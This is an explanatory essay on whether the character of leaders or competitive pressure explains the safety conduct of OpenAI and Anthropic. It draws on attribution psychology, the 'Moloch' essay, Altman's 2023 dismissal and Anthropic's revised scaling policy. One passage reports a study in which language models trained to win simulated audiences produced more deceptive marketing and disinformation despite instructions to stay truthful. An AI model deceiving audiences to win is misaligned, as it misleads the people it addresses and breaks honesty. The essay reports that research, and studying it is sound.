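# Character or Competition: How Observers Explain What AI Companies Do

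## Character, situation and the "Moloch" essay

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI and Anthropic, have made public promises about safety, and some have later weakened them. People who follow the industry explain such conduct in two ways. A character explanation, which psychologists call "dispositional", attributes an action to the lasting traits or motives of the person who did it, such as greed or dishonesty. A situational explanation attributes the action to pressures that would have led most people in the same position to do the same. For an AI company, those pressures include rivals, investors and the lack of any way for all developers to stop together. Observers disagree about which explanation is right when they argue about Sam Altman's leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic's weakened commitment to pause, and the calls in autumn 2026 for a joint slowdown.

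In a hypothetical case, an AI company plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model. After a rival launches a comparable model, the company cuts the tests to two weeks and launches its own. One observer concludes that the chief executive cares more about winning than about safety. Another replies that customers and investors were about to leave for the rival, and that nearly any chief executive would have cut the tests.

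Both observers can accept every fact of the case and still want different remedies. If the chief executive's character explains the decision, the board should replace the chief executive. If the pressure explains it, a successor will face the same rival and cut the tests too, so the remedy is a rule that binds every company at once. A wrong diagnosis leaves the cause in place, since replacing the chief executive does nothing about the pressure, and a dishonest chief executive will look for ways around the new rule.

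### How people judge conduct under pressure

Social psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1960s. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and described it as another student's exam answer. They told some readers that the writer had been free to defend or criticise Castro, and others that the exam question had dictated the side. Each reader then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). In a second experiment, the text was a college debater's opening statement, and the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose.

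| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 |
| Exam answer, side assigned | 44.10 | 22.87 |
| Debate speech, writer chose the side | 57.67 | 22.89 |
| Debate speech, side assigned | 41.33 | 23.74 |

Assigning the position only halved the gap between the two writers' scores, from about 42 points to 21 in the first experiment and from about 35 to 18 in the second. The gap would have disappeared if readers had treated an assigned text as uninformative. Inattention does not explain why it remained, because readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom of choice at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. A third experiment, with tape-recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, gave a similar result.

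Jones and Harris themselves raised the doubt that a debater who hated the assignment could have refused it or left the team. The same doubt applies to a chief executive, who can resign. They also found that readers of the assigned pro-Castro exam answer disagreed widely. These readers' estimates had more than eight times the variance of any other group's, with some discounting the essay almost entirely and others hardly at all. When the text and the circumstances suggested different conclusions, readers seem to have relied on their own opinion of Castro, though the clearest sign of this comes from a group of only seven people.

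The Stanford psychologist Lee Ross gave this tendency its best-known name, the fundamental attribution error, in a 1977 paper, "The Intuitive Psychologist and His Shortcomings". People who make this error explain others' actions by their character and give too little weight to their situation. Ross argued that the habit causes much social misunderstanding, according to Stanford University's obituary of him. Many psychologists prefer the term "correspondence bias" because it does not assume a cause. Gilbert and Malone (1995) proposed four causes in *The Correspondence Bias*. The simplest is that observers do not know what the situation was. An outsider who judges an AI company seldom knows what its investors demanded or what its managers believed about a rival's schedule.

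Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, brought the idea to the online community where much of the argument about AI companies now takes place. In *Correspondence Bias* (2007) he describes a stranger who kicks a vending machine. Onlookers see an angry person, but the stranger's bus was late, his train was early, his report is overdue, and he has just lost his lunch money to the machine for the second day running. Yudkowsky argues from prior probability. Late buses are common and extraordinary tempers are rare, so an observer should consider the bus first. In *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* (2007) he adds that the bias "redoubles" when the action offends the observer, and he advises asking what the offender believed about his own situation. He does not conclude that the offender was right, and he grants that people have dispositions.

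Yudkowsky's story includes a second claim, that people excuse their own conduct by their circumstances but blame other people's on character. Psychologists call this the actor-observer asymmetry. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis pooled 173 published studies of it and found an average effect close to zero. The asymmetry appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones. It is therefore not a general law, but it may well operate in arguments about AI companies, since a broken safety promise is a negative event.

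Some psychologists also deny that the readers in the Castro experiment made a mistake. According to Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, the usual verdict assumes that instructions fully determine what a writer does, and real situations rarely have that much force. They cite a 1980 experiment in which fewer than 70% of students complied with an instruction to write in favour of a controversial school policy. In their own model, situation and disposition add up:

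log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Here, a is the probability that a person takes the action, s is the push from the situation, and d is the push from the person's disposition. In their example, a museum has a donation jar. A visitor with d = 1 donates 73% of the time when nobody is watching (s = 0) and 92% of the time when an attendant is watching (s = 1.5).

The formula can also be used to infer a person's character from her action. Suppose that half of all visitors have d = 1 and the other half d = −1. The chance that a visitor belongs to the more generous half rises from 50% to 73% if she donates unobserved, but only to about 60% if she donates while the attendant watches. Pressure therefore weakens the donation as evidence of her character, but the donation becomes completely uninformative only when s is so large that everybody donates.

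This defence shows that readers may reason soundly from their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. In *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, Jennings (2010) built a similar model that reproduces the Castro results. Jennings also notes that when participants judge essays that other participants were told to write, their estimates of the writers' attitudes are closer to the position in the essay than to the attitudes the writers report. People therefore seem to underestimate how much an instruction constrains a writer. The studies in *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* are harder to reconcile with sound reasoning, because participants had full information about the situation's effect and still showed the bias, even when a simple subtraction would have removed it.

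The fundamental attribution error is a bias in judgment. It gives observers a reason to check an explanation based on character, but it cannot show that the explanation is false, since some people who break promises are dishonest.

### Kelley's three comparison questions

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed a way to check whether character or situation explains what someone does. He treated the ordinary observer as a rough scientist who compares cases before settling on a cause. The observer asks whether others in the same position act alike, whether this person acts the same way in other settings, and whether the person acts this way every time.

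A bus driver pulls away from a stop while a passenger is running towards it. If every driver on the route does the same, and she waits on quieter routes, the timetable is the likely cause. If her colleagues usually wait, but she pulls away day after day and is also short with neighbours and shop assistants, her character is the better explanation. If she has done it only once, the cause is probably something about that day.

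For an AI company, the questions are whether rival developers made the same choice under the same pressure, whether the company's leader behaves similarly where rivals exert no pressure, and whether the behaviour recurs from one launch to the next. The answers will be rough because only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and no two hold quite the same position.

Kelley described how a careful observer would reason, but actual observers are less careful. McArthur (1972) tested predictions from his theory by giving people eight combinations of the kinds of information it covers and comparing their explanations with those of a control group given none. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* summarises research finding that people make least use of information about how others behave in the same position. Yet a situational explanation depends most on that information, so an observer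 who has not asked what the rival companies did has hardly begun to test whether competition was the cause.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

Psychologists' experiments show that observers underrate the influence of situations, but they do not explain how a situation could push well-meaning people into conduct they all regret. To explain this, people who write about AI companies often use *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), Alexander took the name from the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch stands for the machinery of modern civilisation.

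Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, all the others must unite to kill him. Each citizen obeys because he expects the others to enforce the rules, and they enforce them for the same reason, so the system continues without a dictator. Everyone would gain if they all stopped at once, but nobody can safely stop first. Alexander calls whatever seems to drive such a system "Moloch", and adds that nobody literally believes in the demon. Talking as if there were a culprit helps show that nobody is behind the system.

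He then lists fourteen cases that he regards as real or realistic. The most exact is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, whose figures the blog Nintil sets out in a reply to the essay. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution, and each unfiltered farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. With no filters, pollution costs each farm the full $1,000, so nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every owner gains $299 by switching off, whatever the others do, but if they all switch off, they all earn nothing again. A voluntary pact does not help by itself, because an owner earns the most by staying out of it.

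In another example, a garment maker runs a sweatshop in a highly competitive industry. He and his rivals might all like to pay their workers more, but whoever raises wages alone must raise prices, and then loses customers to the others. Arms races between countries follow the same pattern. By Alexander's figures, large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence, mostly on weapons that sit unused, and none can safely disarm while a neighbour stays armed.

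These cases are all multipolar traps, competitions in which each party gains by sacrificing a shared value, so all sacrifice it and none ends up ahead. Blaming bad business conduct on such a trap, Alexander writes, is "not equivalent to" saying that capitalists are greedy, though he allows that some are. In a sufficiently intense competition, business practices do not depend on anyone's greed, and no one has "any choice in the matter".

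Alexander gives four reasons why the traps have not destroyed everything of value. Excess resources let competitors make choices that do not help them win. Physical limits make some cruelty useless, as when starved workers produce less. Competition can also serve people's values directly, as when a coffee grower has to please buyers and attract workers. The last reason is coordination, which in his account requires an agreement and a means of enforcing it, with government as the main example.

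He expects technology to wear down at least the first three, and his coffee example shows how easily one of them fails. If growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers, and the customers don't know about it, competition rewards the growers who use it. A shortened safety test is similar, because customers can see that a model is fast and cheap but can hardly see what the missing six weeks of tests would have found. Some of the people at risk are not even customers.

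### How much choice competition leaves

In terms of the museum formula, Alexander's claim is that s can grow so large that d no longer matters. He acknowledges that this holds only where competition eliminates whoever holds back. Competition is that intense in ten of his fourteen examples. In the other four, which include education and science, it only stops people from fixing something that everyone agrees is wasteful.

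Leading AI companies do not look much like the garment maker. They have raised billions of dollars from investors, which puts them under Alexander's first brake, and a company with that much money can launch six weeks late and survive. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that people who despair over Moloch reason as if competition were perfect, which would require many sellers, identical products, free entry and complete knowledge. Frontier AI has few sellers, products that differ, and an enormous cost of entry. Mowshowitz also answers nearly all of the fourteen examples in a line each, noting that most communities do get most people to pitch in and that people do not keep finding poison in their coffee. He offers no data, but his list does establish that observers can infer little about whether anyone is caught in a trap from the fact that it could exist in theory.

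Defenders of the companies reply that the companies' money gives them less freedom than it seems to. Investors supplied it in the hope of backing a winner, and a company that spends heavily on computing power must soon ask them for more. If it falls behind, it may lose its next round of funding and its best researchers long before it runs out of cash. This pressure is real, but it is a matter of degree, and "we would have lost ground" is a weaker defence than "we would have closed". A leader who offers the weaker defence has decided how much ground a safety test is worth, and such decisions are evidence of character.

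Nintil makes the same objection in terms of motive. Perhaps sweatshop owners pay badly because they care little about their workers, in which case the low wage reflects their preferences, not a failure of coordination. Nintil writes that business practices "are set by people". It also notes that the strongest form of Alexander's argument implies the empirical claim that everyone with the same incentives will behave the same way. That claim answers Kelley's question about how others in the same position behave, and a single company that kept its full tests under equal pressure would count against it.

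Rivals can also reach an agreement. Nintil cites the online payment companies PayPal and X.com, which competed through 100-hour working weeks before merging in 2000, though he concedes that the story may be idealised. He argues more broadly that most real dilemmas repeat, and that people who expect to meet again have good reason to cooperate. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Developers who believe that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system will win permanently do not expect another round, so they have less reason to cooperate. The formal models of an AI race depend on that belief. Mowshowitz exempts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, from his optimism. This exception concerns what such a system could do once it exists and does not excuse the companies building it.

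In Alexander's description of the trap, those who refuse to sacrifice a value are "outcompeted and replaced" by people with fewer scruples. Competition can therefore select leaders as well as put pressure on them. A careful founder may lose the chief executive's post to a bolder one, or may never find investors. The resulting leader really is ruthless, so the character explanation is true of him, and the situation explains why a ruthless person holds the post. If the board dismisses him, the same process may replace him with another ruthless leader.

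Batu El and James Zou produced something like this effect in software in October 2025, in a paper discussed on Language Log. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Training rewarded whatever won, including deception. Because the audiences were simulated and the competitors were programs, the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it affects executives' careers. Mowshowitz suspects that a human version goes further, with people sacrificing what they value mainly so that others will notice and promote them, though he says he has not yet justified this.

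Selection weakens two of the arguments above. Yudkowsky's reasoning from prior probability assumes that the stranger at the vending machine is a more or less average person, but the head of a leading AI company is not someone picked at random. Jennings makes a related point about the Castro experiment, where readers can learn nothing about a writer from an assigned essay only if the instructor assigned sides without regard to the writers' views. The leadership of AI companies isn't assigned that way, since people seek these posts and investors and boards choose among them.

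It also makes the answer to Kelley's first question harder to interpret. If all the leading companies shorten their tests, competitive pressure may be strong enough to make anyone do so, or the industry may have promoted only people willing to do so. To tell these explanations apart, an observer has to look at how the same leaders behaved before they entered the race or in dealings where no rival was pressing them, and at what happened to colleagues who objected.

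## OpenAI: Sam Altman's dismissal and the turn to profit

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that "someone other than Google" should build it first. The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of founders' emails released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. That December, Altman and Musk joined Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers and engineers in founding OpenAI as a nonprofit.

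### Rivals founded on distrust

OpenAI's founders objected to Google partly for personal reasons. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

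By then the founders distrusted one another for much the same reason. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that the company structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself. They told Altman they could not fully trust his judgement because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in early 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

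*Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an April 2026 New Yorker profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes the next split. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *OpenAI #16*. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. While Altman was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, a senior researcher, put that promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied it existed, even as Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and in 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic. In public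 he has given a milder reason for leaving, that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

Judgements of character therefore helped to create the race, because people who thought a particular leader unfit to control AGI set up companies to compete with him. The emails do not rule out that a race would have started anyway, and Facebook had already offered one of OpenAI's first recruits about $1.25 million a year. Distrust does not usually lead people to start a rival company, but these founders expected whoever built AGI first to hold lasting power over everyone else, so even a moderate doubt about someone seemed reason enough.

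In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley told the New Yorker that he proposed a way out of the race between AI laboratories, a coalition that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and "How do we win?" Brockman then suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another for funding. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country had to pay because refusing would be dangerous. Executives thus discussed deliberately creating a multipolar trap and charging governments to take part in it.

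Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious. Hedley has since organised opposition to OpenAI's restructuring, so he is not a neutral witness, but other participants and documents from the time support his account of the plan. However, in January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

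### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman and Brockman a new research unit to run, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

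Many observers concluded that the board had to take Altman back because of the money at stake. The directors of a charity formally controlled the company and owed nothing to investors, but Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and held rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could have hired the staff and continued their work itself. Employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. On this reading, almost any popular chief executive would have been reinstated.

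Others reply that Altman himself had created the financial dependence that saved him. He had negotiated the Microsoft investments and led the company when it began paying staff in equity. He also fought for his job. Farrow and Marantz report that he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. Mowshowitz points out that this does not fit Altman's claim that he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back.

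In an email from June 2015, Altman proposed that researchers' financial reward should be "uncorrelated to what they build", which would remove some of the conflict between profit and safety. He had seen the danger eight years before it defeated his board. Six months after the email, on the day OpenAI launched, he heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 each. To get the best researchers, OpenAI had to pay something like the market rate, and after 2019 it did so with a stake in its own success. Competition explains why staff had so much to lose in 2023, but not why Altman left the board with no practical means of standing up to them.

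The directors made Altman's return easier by refusing to explain their decision. Toner later said that they had acted in secret because they expected him to undermine them if he learned of the plan. Their belief about his character thus led them to act in a way that left employees to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details.

### Raising money and leaving the nonprofit form

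Critics object to three kinds of conduct by Altman, and the answers to Kelley's questions differ for each. The case that competition explains his conduct is strongest for raising capital. OpenAI says its staff had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That September, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016 alone. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI received under $45 million in donations from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else.

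In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the business into a conventional for-profit without the caps, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

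Other founders in the same position also concluded that they needed investors' money, though they agreed on little else and several could not stand one another. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI partly because of the Microsoft deal, took billions from Amazon and Google. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose, but had dropped that status by 2024. Musk had also wanted a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, with 50% to 60% of the equity for himself. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make them more independent, until Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported.

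Altman has repeatedly sought very large sums, both for OpenAI and for other ventures. In 2017 he told US intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions in public money to match a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He promised one official evidence of this project but never supplied it. In 2024 he was seeking five to seven trillion dollars for a chip venture. Observers who explain this by his character usually cite a desire for power. Personal greed is a poor explanation, since he took no direct equity in OpenAI.

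A need for capital also does not settle how much of the company the charity should have kept. Holden Karnofsky, who is Amodei's brother-in-law and was a director at the time of the capped-profit conversion, objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the meeting show him voting against it, but the official minutes list an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. No other leading laboratory began as a charity, so observers cannot compare OpenAI's treatment of its donors with a rival's.

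In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and still raised tens of billions of dollars afterwards. Competition therefore cannot have required everything OpenAI's leaders first asked for.

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the conversion broke a promise. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission he had funded with $38 million. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, a reversal of the conversion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers offered a structural defence, arguing that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. On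 18 May 2026 the court dismissed the claims after a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors concluded that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 and had missed a three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

The verdict form covered only timing, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out, so the jury did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

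### The promise to the safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, which Farrow and Marantz say may have been worth more than $1 billion. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told them that the team received between 1% and 2%, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

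Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team together, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic within two weeks. He evidently blamed OpenAI's leaders more than the industry, since Anthropic faced the same competitors.

Some of this conduct was common at the time. Microsoft laid off its whole ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November. When computing power is scarce, every company is tempted to give it to products that bring in revenue. The pattern has also recurred at OpenAI, which disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. It is hard to say whether Altman would act the same way without rivals, because he has never run an AI laboratory that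 had none.

OpenAI promised a specific share of its computing power, 20%, and neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had announced a comparable commitment. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is true, a later shortage of resources cannot explain why OpenAI broke the promise, since its leaders had reason to doubt it from the start. Competition may still explain why they made it. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", and OpenAI needed to keep researchers who might have left for a rival. But OpenAI could have offered them a smaller share and delivered it, so promising 20% counts against the people who chose to do so.

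### Candour with directors and departing staff

Competition explains least about the charge for which the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages and other material on Altman's conduct. Farrow and Marantz describe his file and Amodei's notes as containing no "smoking gun" but many smaller alleged deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people and misrepresenting safety requirements. Altman also briefed the directors for many hours without telling them that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before a required safety review. McCauley learned of the release from an employee as she left a meeting.

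Witnesses at the 2026 trial repeated several of these complaints under oath. Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause", Newsday reported. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* recorded Altman telling the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and that there had been "misunderstandings", but that he had not tried to deceive the board.

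Altman and OpenAI's lawyers also attacked Musk's character. He testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and have it pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) still identified no decisive document. The trial mainly added sworn testimony to what journalists had already reported.

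Kelley's question about other settings matters most here, because Altman had led organisations before he had any rival in AI. Senior employees at Loopt, his first start-up, twice asked its board to remove him for what they called "deceptive and chaotic" behaviour. That episode appears in the OpenAI Files, a collection drawn mostly from earlier reporting that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. Why Altman left Y Combinator in 2019 is less clear. Some former colleagues attribute his departure to distrust, but Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, says that he only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

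Many of the accusers have reasons to be hostile. Amodei, Musk, Sutskever and Murati all went on to found competing companies. The employees who signed the 2023 letter supported Altman, but most of them had a financial stake in his return. Still, the complaints come from people who worked with Altman at different times and did not all like one another. They also concern matters with no obvious connection to a rival company, such as which of two people gets a job.

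Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people, and most described Altman as unusually driven to gain power, as Mother Jones (2026) noted in its summary. One director told them that he combined a strong wish to please with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former director, thought he could convince himself of whatever he was pitching, and did not see him as a "Machiavellian villain". Her judgement is kinder but still explains his conduct by his character, and the board would be no better informed if he believed the false things he told it.

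Mowshowitz suggests that Altman may have followed incentives throughout. Altman spoke of AI's dangers when doing so attracted idealistic researchers, and played them down once such talk hurt the business. He has also publicly called for regulation while OpenAI lobbied to weaken it. Such lobbying is common in the industry. Google and Meta joined OpenAI in opposing California's main AI safety bill in 2024. If Mowshowitz is right, pressure and character are hard to separate in Altman's case, because the trait in question is a readiness to adapt to pressure.

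In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained the provision and had his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

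Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. Any company has an incentive to keep former employees quiet, so the clause alone is weak evidence about the people who run it. The threat to take back earned pay is stronger evidence, because no rival is known to have made it. Altman may have signed the terms without reading them, in which case he was careless and the leaders who drafted them carry more of the blame.

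### Toner and McCauley's argument

Toner and McCauley, the two directors who left the board when Altman returned, blamed him in an article for the Economist in May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying" and that his conduct had weakened its oversight of safety. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's unusual structure would let it govern itself, but had concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called on governments to regulate the whole industry rather than recommending a better chief executive.

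Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the two women's account and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But OpenAI never published a written report, so outsiders have to rely on the new board's account of what the review found about Altman's candor with directors. Farrow and Marantz found that even some directors doubted the review's integrity.

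Toner and McCauley's conclusion does not depend on who is right about Altman, because a regulator would constrain a dishonest leader and also protect an honest one from being undercut by rivals. But their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. It comes from one board, which declined to explain itself and lost to an exceptionally persuasive man while a large share sale was pending. A board that had published its reasons on the first day, or had faced a less able opponent, might have won.

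## Anthropic: the weakened commitment to pause

If Altman's character were the main reason for OpenAI's conduct, people who distrusted him should have behaved differently once they ran their own company. Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic have since competed with OpenAI for much the same researchers, computing power and investors. Anthropic is therefore a rough natural experiment, with different leaders under most of the same pressure.

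The experiment has flaws. Anthropic's founders shared OpenAI's belief that somebody would build the technology anyway, and Amodei had helped to lead the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. The founders also chose to enter the race, while people who thought no careful company should enter it did not start AI companies. If the two companies behave alike, the cause may be competition or a conviction that both sets of founders already held. Differences are easier to interpret, because they suggest that competitive pressure left some room for choice.

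### What the policy promised

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. If a model became able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. In May 2025 the company activated one such set, ASL-3, which includes protections against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests. If the required safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic was to stop developing and releasing more capable models. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company called this a public commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

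Anthropic's commitment always allowed exceptions. In the first version, the company could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the same danger levels without equivalent protection. The promise depended on what its competitors did well before 2026, but the clause was in a footnote and many people thought the promise was binding.

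On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its commitment to the ASL-3 protections, regardless of what its rivals do. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

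To make up for this, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. An outside expert must review a report only if it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has removed important information from the report. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic will mostly set its own goals and judge its own progress.

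An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match theirs |
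| One rival adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation where people most wanted a delay. The promise about a clear lead may not apply often either. The critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects any lead to last less than a month. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which leaves the decision with its leaders.

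### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explains the change mainly by its situation. It calls pausing a "collective action problem" because the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others went on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and keeping up with rivals.

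In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed slow government action and tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Anthropic doubted that such evidence would persuade other companies or governments to act. It also cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

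Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on faults in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the danger levels, because a different finding could have obliged Anthropic to stop. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. His account is still awkward for Anthropic, since it implies that even people who cared about safety felt that pressure to understate the danger.

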